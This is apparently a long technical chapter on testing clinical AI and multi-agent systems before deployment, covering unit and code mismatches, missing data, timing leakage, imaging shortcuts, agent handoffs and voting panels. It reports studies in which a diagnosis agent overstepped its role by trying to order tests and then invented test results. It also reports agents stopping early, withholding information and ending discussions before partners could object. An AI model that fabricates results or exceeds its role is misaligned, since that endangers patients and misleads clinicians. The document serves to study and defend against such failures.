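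The new model is clearly better, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The results may also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the model was already alerting doctors, whose orders for cultures and antibiotics helped determine who counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues consider this a limited problem, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the old model had already been prompting doctors. All four sites had fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how it performs without that step. The study also did not measure whether patients did better.

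### Units, codes and reference ranges

The creatinine fault in the invented emergency department can occur with any test that laboratories report in more than one unit. A glucose result, for example, is a number about 18 times larger in milligrams per decilitre than in millimoles per litre. A model with a fixed threshold at least makes the same mistake every time, but a language model may be less predictable because it can infer the missing unit from the size of the number and infer a different one on the next run.

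If one creatinine result in ten comes from a bedside analyser that uses a different unit, the hospital-wide median hardly moves, so the mismatch can go unnoticed. It is easy to see when the results are plotted separately for each analyser on a logarithmic scale, because the two groups will be about 88-fold apart. The hospital should take these results from the live feed that the agent will read, since a research database may already contain corrected units.

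If the local laboratory uses a code that the model does not recognise, the value usually becomes missing, and the software may raise no error. The model then treats a patient whose lactate was measured as if it had not been. To check for this, the hospital can count how often each input reaches the model and compare that with the laboratory's own count. If the laboratory reports 900 lactate results a month and the model receives 40, there is a problem with how the codes are mapped.

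*Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends common data models such as OMOP, which give hospitals a shared set of tables and codes. This makes a model easier to move between hospitals, but someone still has to map each local code correctly. Two codes can also have the same name but cover different things. A "glucose" result might come from blood, urine or spinal fluid, and a check only for unmapped codes will not detect if the model receives the wrong one.

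Reference ranges matter when an agent reads the laboratory's "high" or "low" flag instead of the number. Laboratories set their own ranges, partly because their assays differ, so the same blood sample can be "high" in one hospital and normal in another. The hospital can apply both the development site's ranges and its own to a month of results and count how many flags change. If the agent uses a language model, the hospital can also submit the same result with each unit, with no unit and with each flag, to see whether the agent's output depends on the unit or the flag.

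### Missing values and what they mean

A blank in a medical record can mean that nobody asked the question, that the answer was no, or that the answer is in another system. The new triage template in the hypothetical emergency department caused harm because the intake agent always interpreted a blank as "no".

The absence of a test can also carry information about risk. Suppose doctors at the development hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis. The model may learn to associate any lactate result with higher risk. If the next hospital measures lactate in everyone, the model will overestimate risk there, even though the data are more complete. A hospital that aims only to reduce missing data could therefore make such a model less accurate.

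Whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk can depend on which input is missing. *DT-ICU* (2026), a model for monitoring intensive care patients, missed many high-risk patients when tested without data on procedures, and produced many false positives when tested without measurements of urine, drainage and other outputs.

Missing inputs are a particular problem for systems that give each type of data its own agent. *AgentRx* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2026) tested such systems on records from a hospital in Boston. Of the 4,925 patients in the test set for predicting death, 1,174 had a suitable chest X-ray. An imaging agent would have had nothing to read for about three-quarters of the patients, and the rest of the system has to avoid treating its missing output as a normal scan.

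A local check starts with a table of how often each input is missing, by unit and by hour since arrival. The hospital then compares outcomes in patients with and without a given input. If sepsis was three times as common in patients with a lactate result as in other patients at the development site, but is about equally common in both groups locally, a missing result no longer predicts lower risk. Finally, the hospital can take complete local records, delete inputs in the patterns it found, run the model again and see how many patients cross the alert threshold. Deleting values at random would be easier but less realistic, because related inputs tend to go missing together on a busy night shift.

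These checks deserve as much attention as comparing patient populations. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed systems in one healthcare organization and found that worsening performance was more strongly associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patient population.

### When each input becomes available

A retrospective dataset can give a model information that it would not have had when making a live prediction. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 08:00 and the result reaches the record at 09:10. If the dataset files the result under 08:00, the model will have it for an 08:30 prediction in testing but not in live use. This makes the model look better in testing than it will be in use.

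Some inputs are available in time for a prediction but too late to make it useful. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who has ordered them probably already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little. Wong and colleagues checked for this problem in their 2026 study by moving the prediction deadline earlier, to the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The second model's AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, so its predictions did not merely reflect what doctors already knew.

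The second model also has a timing problem. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. At a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, so each should calculate its own figure.

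To find such problems, the hospital needs to know when each recorded event happened, when someone entered it and when the agent could read it. It can then replay old cases using only the entries the agent could have read at the time of each prediction. If the agent performs worse than in the ordinary retrospective test, some of its earlier score depended on information that arrived late. Many records keep only one timestamp, and Mou and colleagues list imprecise timestamps among the problems of sepsis data. When timestamps are missing or imprecise, running the agent silently on live data for a few weeks is more trustworthy than replaying old cases.

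Free text needs extra care because clinicians revise notes and write summaries after the fact. Al Jorf and Shamout took patients' histories from discharge notes and kept only information from before admission to intensive care. This is a sensible precaution, but the doctor who wrote the note already knew how the stay had ended, which may have influenced what they included.

### Image equipment and note style

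Scanners, software and local practices affect images in ways unrelated to disease. A model can learn to use these effects if they correlate with the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on images from Mount Sinai, one on images from the NIH and one on both. The table gives the AUROC of each.

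| Trained on | Mount Sinai test images | NIH test images | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network's AUROC was 0.931 on the combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. The AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so in roughly three-quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A network could order those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

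A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because most other regions of the image also revealed it.

Zech and colleagues then tested the effect of prevalence by varying it artificially in the training images. When 5% of the images from each hospital, Mount Sinai and the NIH, showed pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is fairly strong evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of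 the images there showed pneumonia.

The detector would also have been nearly useless as an alarm at the NIH. At thresholds that caught 95% of cases, the network trained at Mount Sinai had a positive predictive value of 48% there and 1.4% at the NIH. Almost all of the drop came from the lower prevalence at the NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43% to 17.5%, but if it had stayed the same, the positive predictive value at the NIH would still have been only about 2%.

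Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the departments apart without error, and because pneumonia was more common on the wards, it could use the department to help predict the disease. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images manually.

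A hospital can repeat both parts of this study. It can train a small classifier to predict the scanner or department from the image, which shows whether a shortcut is available. It should then calculate the clinical model's AUROC separately for each scanner and department. If the pooled AUROC is much higher than every separate one, the clinical model is probably using the shortcut.

The way clinicians write notes affects both the inputs and the labels. Zech and colleagues labeled the Mount Sinai images using software that processed radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive when the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other two sites were stricter, so some of the difference in prevalence may reflect how cautiously radiologists write.

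Language-model agents face the same problem with abbreviations, templates and text that doctors copy from earlier notes. To test for it, clinicians can mark the important facts in a few hundred local notes and compare them with what the agent extracts, separately for each department and type of author. They can also rewrite some notes in another department's style without changing the facts, and check that the agent's answer stays the same.

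### Written test cases and real encounters

A language model can pass all of these checks even though it was tested on the wrong task. An exam question usually gives the patient's history, physical findings and test results in one paragraph, and its author has already decided which facts matter. In practice, someone has to ask for those facts, order the tests and decide when to stop gathering information.

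*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned MedQA examination questions into simulated clinical encounters. In the worst case, diagnostic accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level. Agents based on Claude 3.5 did better than those based on other models in most settings. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the fall is probably a poor guide to how current models would perform.

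*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes a version of AgentClinic in which a doctor agent has up to 20 turns by default to question a simulated patient and request measurements from another agent. A separate model then judges whether the final diagnosis matches the stored answer. The simulated patient is also a language model, and may be more cooperative than a real patient who is confused, in pain or speaking a second language. A good score would not show that an agent can take a history in an emergency department.

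An agent's accuracy can fall even if its medical knowledge is unchanged, because it may not obtain the facts it needs. Suppose it makes the right diagnosis in 90% of cases when it has the decisive fact and in 20% when it does not. If it obtains that fact in only 60% of encounters, its accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. Asking better questions would raise its accuracy, but more medical training data might not.

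A hospital can test an agent that reads records by giving it old cases cut off at several points, such as after triage, after the first blood results and at admission. When the record doesn't yet contain enough information, a request for the missing test should count as a good answer. An agent that talks to patients needs live encounters with actors or supervised volunteers, because an old record contains only the answers to questions that someone asked. In a chain of agents, the diagnosis agent also has to work from another agent's summary, which is another unfamiliar input.

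### Predicting deaths in intensive care

*When Teamwork Fails*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined how multi-agent systems go wrong when they predict deaths in intensive care from several types of data. Only its abstract appears to be public. It reports three structural failures and claims that more complex systems become disproportionately sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The abstract does not name the failures or quantify the sensitivity, so for now the claim is only a reason to run a test.

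AgentRx, a separate study of the same task, reports full results. Al Jorf and Shamout used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care stays, including vital signs, chest X-rays, radiology reports and patient histories. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, and for a conventional model trained for this kind of prediction.

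| Arrangement | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 0.877 | 0.019 |
| One agent with all the data | 0.756 | 0.023 |
| Agents summarise the vital signs, a final judge sees the other data | 0.762 | 0.039 |
| One agent per data type, majority vote | 0.748 | 0.111 |
| One agent per data type, debate | 0.631 | 0.091 |
| Lead agent that can call in experts | 0.599 | 0.051 |

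Splitting the data among agents did not help, and some ways of combining their answers seriously hurt performance. The only multi-agent design that matched the single agent had a final judge with direct access to most of the original data. This fits the earlier advice to give one component access to everything a decision depends on. The conventional model beat all of these designs by a wide margin.

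The paper's claim about calibration is weaker. Al Jorf and Shamout conclude that adding data types improves the calibration of single agents and worsens that of majority votes. The vote's calibration error did rise with Qwen, from 0.068 with two data types to 0.111 with four, but it fell from 0.068 to 0.050 with HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model. The error of the single agent based on LLaVA-Med, another medical model, rose from 0.755 to 0.835 as it received more data. An error that large makes its stated risks almost meaningless as probabilities, and a downstream agent should not use them as such.

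A hospital can measure sensitivity to input changes by taking a few hundred local cases and making changes that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the blood results or converting a value to a different unit. It then counts how often the final recommendation changes, both for the multi-agent system and for a single agent given the same data. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the hospital also has to run the unchanged cases several times. If 5% of recommendations change on an identical rerun, a rate of 6% after reordering the blood results is no cause for concern, but a rate of 20% is.

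## Testing the handoffs between agents

Checks on local data show whether each agent can handle the records it will receive. But most agents in a chain also work on text that an earlier agent wrote, and that text does not exist until the agents run together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, points out that interactions among components can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. A Stanford study of emergency patients shows how this can happen in a diagnostic chain.

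### Building a system from the best components

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,400 patients who came to one hospital's emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The researchers split diagnosis into three tasks: requesting examinations, blood tests and scans; classifying laboratory values as high, normal or low; and ranking the possible diagnoses. A separate language model looked up and returned only the requested results.

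The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts and divided the rest into two halves of 1,190. On the first half, eight language models each did the whole job alone. The researchers picked the best model for each of the three tasks and combined them into a "best of breed" system. On the second half, they compared 26 multi-agent systems, including this one, with the eight single agents.

The table shows five of the 34 systems. Coverage is the share of guideline-recommended examinations, blood tests and scans that the system requested.

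| Gathers information | Interprets laboratory values | Diagnoses | Coverage | Laboratory values classified correctly | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 85.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 71% | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 85.8% | 72.8% |
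| One agent: Gemini 2.0 Flash | same agent | same agent | 67% | 80.7% | 75.6% |

The system built from the best components (first row) made the correct diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the best multi-agent system (second row). It beat only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and did worse than seven of the eight single agents.

The best multi-agent system beat the best single agent by less than two percentage points. Some of that lead may be luck, because the system was the highest scorer of 26 on the same test cases. The study is much better evidence about how to test a multi-agent system than about whether to build one.

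### From missing tests to invented results

Part of the problem was how the researchers chose the gathering agent. They divided each model's coverage by the number of tests it ordered, which favors models that order few tests. The gathering agent in the first row scored better on this measure than the one in the second, although it missed more of the recommended tests. Across all 34 systems, the measure had almost no correlation with correct diagnoses (ρ = −0.06).

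GPT-4o also behaved differently once it had only one task. In the selection round, it covered 64% of the recommended items, and the researchers required more than 50%. As a dedicated gathering agent it covered 46%, which would have failed that requirement. Similarly, Gemini 2.0 Flash was selected for diagnosing 78% of cases correctly, but it had gathered the information for those cases itself.

The failure then developed in steps:

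1. GPT-4o declared that it had finished although essential information was missing. Bedi and colleagues found this in 84 of the 1,190 cases (7.06%). Scans for pancreatitis were a particular gap.
2. The orchestrator moved on to the next agents. It followed a fixed sequence and did not go back to the gathering agent.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had to rank the diagnoses, tried to order more tests in 165 cases (13.87%). Its role did not allow this.
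4. It then invented test results, also in 165 cases.

In the best multi-agent system, information was insufficient in 1.93% of cases, the diagnosis agent tried to order tests in 0.76%, and it invented results in 0.42%.

The sequence is plausible, but it doesn't explain every invented result. Even if all 84 cases with insufficient information led to an invention, that leaves 81 of the 165 without this cause. Perhaps the diagnosis agent wanted more evidence than a reviewer would have considered essential. In 174 cases, the best system was right and the best-of-breed system wrong. Bedi and colleagues attributed 81 of these to invented results, 63 to insufficient information and 30 to other failures. (The accuracy figures imply that the best-of-breed system was right and the other wrong in about 58 cases.)

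This failure differs from the lost kidney warning in the invented emergency department. Each agent in the Stanford study received the complete conversation history, so more reliable message delivery would not have helped. The diagnosis agent needed a permitted way to report that a test was missing, and the orchestrator needed a route back to the gathering agent.

#### Were the models incompatible?

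Bedi and colleagues suspect that models from different families work poorly together because they write and read information in different styles. Median accuracy was 71.2% for systems with three different models, 74.8% for those with two and 74.3% for those that used one model throughout. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The comparison also has a confounder. Four of the six systems with three different models used GPT-4o to gather information, and every system that used GPT-4o in that role scored fairly low, between 67.4% and 71.9%. Even the system that used GPT-4o for all three tasks scored only 71.0%.

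In the full results, replacing only the gathering agent in the best-of-breed system with Claude or Llama raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Replacing only the diagnosis agent raised it by three points with Claude and four with Llama. The choice of model therefore mattered for both agents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have performed especially badly when information was sparse. A general incompatibility between model families is possible, but the study gives only weak evidence for it.

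#### How far the result applies

All the cases came from one hospital, and every patient had one of four diseases, a much easier list than an emergency doctor faces. The orchestrator was simple, and the agents could not discuss a case. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may invent results less often, but they would still have no permitted way to request a missing test. A hospital's own system may have different error rates, but the hospital can check it for the same sequence of events.

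### Failures in other multi-agent systems

The largest collection of coordination failures comes from outside medicine. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined traces from seven multi-agent systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems or did general office and web tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups, a taxonomy they named MAST. The paper's April 2025 version covered about 200 traces, and its October version covers 1,642.

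| Group | Examples | Share of failures, April 2025 | Share of failures, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, drifting from the task | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all | 21.3% | 23.5% |

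These are shares of the failures found, so they do not measure how often a system fails. In the April version, repeating a step was the most common failure type, at 17.1%. Not asking for clarification accounted for 11.7%, while withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together made up less than 2%. If hospital systems are similar, a team that looks only for lost messages will miss most coordination failures, including cases where an agent should have asked a question and didn't.

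The labels are reasonably consistent but still open to dispute. When three annotators first applied a draft of the taxonomy, they agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.88 after several rounds of revisions to the definitions. A language model then labelled traces, and its kappa against the experts was 0.77.

The middle group, misalignment between agents, is probably the least reliable. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, started with 423 traces that MAST's public dataset places in this group. They set aside 258 because the supposed partner was only a program that executed code, with no knowledge or intentions to misunderstand. That number is approximate because they hand-checked only eight of the 258. They then coded 242 traces from other systems and found only 39 in which an agent had clearly failed to account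 for what its partner knew. Many of the others may still be real failures, but better communication would not necessarily fix them.

The three groups are still useful as a list of places to test. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches them to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final output. The Stanford system had a weakness in each place. Its instructions gave the diagnosis agent no way to request a test, the gathering agent passed on too little information, and no component checked whether the results behind a diagnosis existed.

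MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their information private. This is closer to the situation of a hospital that buys agents from several suppliers and can inspect only the messages. Some of these failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as when agents don't discover another agent's useful capability. Others are more severe forms of failures in MAST, such as when one agent distorts a task's scope while delegating it to another.

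### When each agent has half of the facts

MAST classifies failures after they happen. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance agents lose when they have to share information. It tested 11 models from seven companies on 32 types of puzzle, such as finding a route through a maze or scheduling meetings. In one condition, a single agent saw the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. In the other, two copies of the same model exchanged messages, and each saw only a part of the puzzle that was not enough to solve it.

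The "tax" is the difference in average score, which Sun and colleagues also express as a fraction of the single agent's score:

relative loss = (single agent's score − pair's score) ÷ single agent's score

On average, pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent. The researchers then gave one agent both partial views, in the same form a pair would have received, and it kept 93–99% of its full score. One agent could therefore combine the facts easily, and 80–86% of the loss came from splitting the work between two agents.

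Sun and colleagues describe four stages at which the conversation can go wrong. They tested a remedy for each by adding an instruction to the agents' prompts, then removed the four instructions one at a time. The clinical examples in the table are invented.

| Stage | What the agent fails to do | Example in the emergency department | Loss recovered without this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Base each claim on information that an agent actually has | The medication agent cites a creatinine result that nobody measured | 27.7% |
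| Querying | Ask its partner for a missing fact | It does not ask whether a result exists | 18.4% |
| Integration | Combine both sets of facts before deciding | It never considers the drug and the kidney result together | 36.3% |
| Re-derivation | Recalculate the partner's answer before accepting it | The summary agent copies the dose without checking it | 9.9% |

With all four instructions, the pairs recovered 38.3% of their loss (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%). Removing the instruction to recalculate hurt performance the most, while removing the one about integration made little difference. The absolute improvement was modest, at 7.9 points on a 100-point scale in the main results and 3.7 in an appendix that averages over 31 puzzles.

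In 67% of the failed runs, the agents failed at two or more stages, and in 22% they failed at all four. A language model identified the stages at which they failed, and its agreement with human experts was substantial for the first three stages but only moderate for the last. In one maze, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but not the walls, and the two agreed on a route around the nonexistent walls. In another maze, an agent's combined map showed a wall in a square that the agent described as open when it checked the map a few lines later. The agent ended the conversation before its partner could object.

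Stronger models lost less of their score when working in pairs. The weakest lost about half, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on scheduling and logic puzzles. This is another reason to think the Stanford error rates are out of date. In three pairings of a strong model with a weak one, Sun and colleagues saw no difference between models from the same company and models from different ones. This doesn't support the idea that different companies' models are incompatible, but three pairings are too few to rule it out.

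The puzzles are very different from medical cases, because each has a single right answer that a program can check and only two agents took part. The four stages are still easy to recognise in the Stanford failure, where one agent stopped asking too early and another based its diagnosis on results that did not exist.

### Omissions in discharge summaries

In a Stanford hospital pilot reported in JAMA Network Open, a stepwise language-model workflow produced 1,274 discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay for their next doctor. Reviewers found omissions in 25% of the summaries they examined.

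The workflow is at most a simple chain. It counts as a multi-agent system in the broad sense used here if each step has its own task, but not in the narrower sense that Fan and colleagues use. So the pilot provides evidence about stepwise processing but little about teams of agents.

The 25% also applies only to the summaries that someone reviewed. If clinicians tended to review the ones that looked wrong, the rate in the rest could be lower. The figure doesn't show where a fact was lost, or whether a single model would have left out just as much. One step may have failed to extract the fact from the notes, or a later step may have cut it to save space. To find out which, a tester has to compare the facts in each step's input with those in its output.

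Omissions are hard to notice. A doctor can question a strange sentence in a summary, but if the summary leaves out a blood thinner, the doctor sees nothing to question unless they already know about the drug.

### Wrong patients, old data and endless loops

Some faults are familiar from ordinary software and unrelated to how well an agent reasons. A hospital can usually prevent them with ordinary software. The examples again come from the invented department.

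**Lost patient identity.** The laboratory agent labels its warning with a bed number. Before the orchestrator delivers the warning, a nurse moves the patient and another patient takes the bed. The warning goes to the second patient's record, so the first patient gets a dangerous painkiller and the second misses a suitable one. To test for this, a team can run two patients with similar names at the same time and swap their beds halfway through, because tests that process one patient at a time will never detect the problem.

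An agent can act on **stale state**, which is data that has changed since the agent copied it. For example, the medication agent reads a normal creatinine result at 08:00 and keeps a copy. A new result at 11:00 is much higher, but the agent still uses its copy when it proposes a drug at 11:30. The 08:00 result was correct when the agent read it, and the agent reasons correctly from it, but the copy is out of date. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites reports of such stale reads in deployed agent systems, and of conflicts in which two agents write to the same record.

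An orchestrator can duplicate work by retrying a call that was only slow. Suppose it waits 30 seconds for the medication agent, treats the call as failed and calls again. Both calls eventually succeed, and the doctor sees two orders for morphine. A repeated order can harm a patient, while a repeated analysis only wastes money. Each order should carry an identifier that stays the same across retries, so the ordering system can recognise and discard the second copy.

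In endless delegation, agents keep handing a question to each other without answering it. For example, the diagnosis agent asks the laboratory agent whether a result is dangerous, and the laboratory agent replies that this depends on the diagnosis and passes the question back. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops and unlimited retries.

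A limit on the number of messages stops a loop but does not produce a good answer. Sun and colleagues capped each conversation at 50 exchanges. About 4% of the completed runs reached the cap, and those runs scored 0.24 on average, compared with 0.64 for runs that ended normally. When agents in a clinical system reach their limit, the orchestrator should therefore pass the case to a person and show what is still unresolved, rather than present the last proposal as a conclusion.

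### A fixed message format

Agents can exchange free text, but a program cannot easily check it. A fixed format with required fields lets the orchestrator reject an incomplete message before another agent acts on it. The lost kidney warning might look like this:

| Field | Content | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and visit | Two identifiers from the hospital record | Bed numbers and names can change or repeat |
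| Finding | Creatinine 203; kidney concern: yes | A program can use a coded answer without searching for a phrase |
| Unit | Micromoles per litre | 203 and 2.3 can be the same result in different units |
| Time | Blood drawn 10:20, result available 11:05 | A later agent can tell whether the result is current |
| Source | Number of the original laboratory result | A later agent can check the value itself |
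| Uncertainty | Single result, no earlier value for comparison | A new injury and a long-standing illness may need different care |
| Required recipients | Medication agent, diagnosis agent | The orchestrator can check that both received the message |

The "kidney concern" field needs at least three possible values: yes, no and not assessed. The original medication agent treated a missing warning as a sign of healthy kidneys. With the new format, it can propose ketorolac only if the value is "no".

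The source field should point to the original result, not another agent's account of it. Otherwise, three agents repeating the same mistake can look like three sources. The uncertainty field matters for a similar reason. In one of the prediction-market tests by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

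An agent can fill every field of a message with invented data, and a program that checks only for blank fields will accept the message. The program should therefore look up the result number and compare the patient, value, unit and time with the laboratory's record.

### Withheld, delayed and contradictory inputs

The next step is to damage the messages deliberately and observe how the system responds. The kidney warning shows why tests of single agents are not enough. The laboratory agent writes a correct warning when given a creatinine of 203. The medication agent avoids ketorolac when given that warning, and correctly proposes it when given no warning for a patient with healthy kidneys. All three tests pass, yet the complete system fails because the orchestrator sends the warning only to the diagnosis agent.

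These tests use the whole system:

| Change to the case | What a safe system should do |
|---|---|
| None: creatinine is 203 with the right unit | Avoid ketorolac and mention the kidneys in the summary |
| Remove the kidney message | Report that kidney function is unknown and ask for the result |
| Delay the message until after the drug proposal | Withdraw the proposal and run the medication agent again |
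| Add an earlier result of 80 from the same morning | Use the later result, show both and flag the rapid rise |
| Add the same result as 2.3 milligrams per decilitre | Recognise that the two values agree |
| Label the message with another patient's identifier | Reject the message and alert a person |
| Healthy control: creatinine is 80 and the message says "no" | Allow ketorolac if nothing else rules it out |

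The original system proposes ketorolac in every row because its medication agent never receives a comment from the laboratory agent, so it passes only the healthy control. It would have appeared to work well in a demonstration that used mostly healthy patients.

Removing the message also reveals a second fault. If the team repairs the orchestrator so that it sends warnings to both agents, the first row passes but the second still fails, because the medication agent treats a missing message as a sign that nothing is wrong. The same patient would be in danger again if the laboratory's connection failed. The team has to correct both the routing and the assumption, and an ordinary program should block ketorolac unless the kidney field contains an explicit "no".

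The same method would suit the Stanford system. A tester could remove the result of the lipase test, a blood test for pancreatitis, from cases that need it. The diagnosis agent should name the missing test and send the case back. A program can then compare every result the agent mentions with the results in the trace. Any result without a match was either invented or seriously miscopied.

The tests should also measure the harm done by too much caution. A system that refuses to propose any painkiller until every blood result is back will pass most of the tests in the table but leave patients in pain. The team should count how often the system blocks a suitable drug, and check whether it offers an alternative or asks the doctor when treatment can't wait.

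### Swapping components

When a test fails, swapping in known outputs can show where the fault lies. First, the team replaces the laboratory agent's output with a warning that a clinician has written. The system still proposes ketorolac, so a better laboratory agent would not help. Next, the team puts the same warning directly into the medication agent's input. The proposal becomes safe. The fault must lie between those two points, which leaves only the orchestrator. (Finding the responsible agent after a real incident is harder and has its own section.)

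A team should also swap in the real alternatives it might use, such as a cheaper model or a supplier's next version. Changing one agent at a time is a good start, but it can miss failures that occur only when several agents change. Two versions of each of the department's five agents give 2⁵ = 32 possible systems. Few hospitals will test all 32 in full, but a hospital can run a small set of dangerous cases on every combination and the complete test set on the one it intends to use.

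The fixed format should make some swaps safer. If an agent writes "renal impairment" instead of "kidney warning" after a supplier's update but still fills in the coded kidney field, the change of wording doesn't matter. If it leaves the field blank, the orchestrator rejects the message and someone finds out at once.

### Scoring the whole system

The final score should come from complete runs on cases that the team did not use to choose the components. Scoring only diagnoses and drug proposals can hide dangerous behaviour. For example, an agent that invents a raised lipase result may still name the right disease. The team should therefore report invented results, unauthorised actions, messages attached to the wrong patient and missed warnings separately, even when the final answer is right.

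Following important facts from agent to agent also helps. Suppose a team places 200 kidney warnings in its test cases. The laboratory agent reports 190 of them, and 150 reach the medication agent, which acts on 148.

| Step | Warnings that survive | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| In the test cases | 200 | – |
| In the laboratory agent's output | 190 | 95% |
| In the medication agent's input | 150 | 79% |
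| Reflected in the drug proposal | 148 | 99% |

Overall, 74% of the warnings have the intended effect. Both agents appear to perform well on their own, but 40 of the 52 losses occur in the handoff. Training a better laboratory agent could prevent at most ten of these losses, even if all ten warnings then had the intended effect.

The number of test cases determines which faults a team can expect to see. If an error occurs in a proportion *p* of independent cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the Stanford best-of-breed system's rate of 13.87%, a team needs 21 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one invented result. At the best multi-agent system's rate of 0.42%, it needs about 710. A team may therefore find faults in a badly matched system by testing it on 20 patients, but it can't establish that a better system is safe with so few.

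## Testing whether agreement among agents means anything

A panel can do better than one agent only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, and each is right in 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), or 89.6% of the time. If the agents always err on the same patients, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one agent.

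Real panels mostly lie between these extremes. A simple way to model them is to assume that the three agents act as copies of one another in a share *c* of cases and independently in the rest:

P(majority correct) = c × 80% + (1 − c) × 89.6%

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two agents' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Majority correct | Votes that are unanimous | Unanimous votes that are correct |
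|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| 0.77 | 82.2% | 89% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

The last two columns matter most to a clinician deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel. As errors become more correlated, the agents agree more often and their agreement becomes less reliable.

### Why agents share errors

Agents that run on the same base model share its training, so they tend to make the same errors. Prompting one copy to act as a radiologist and another as a surgeon changes what each emphasises but adds no knowledge. Language models generate text partly at random, so the copies don't always give the same answer, and their errors are not perfectly correlated.

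Agents also lose independence when they read one another's answers. Suppose one of the three agents answers first, and each of the others copies that answer in half of cases. If either copies, the first agent's answer has two votes out of three, so it decides the result in at least 75% of cases. The majority is then right only 82.4% of the time.

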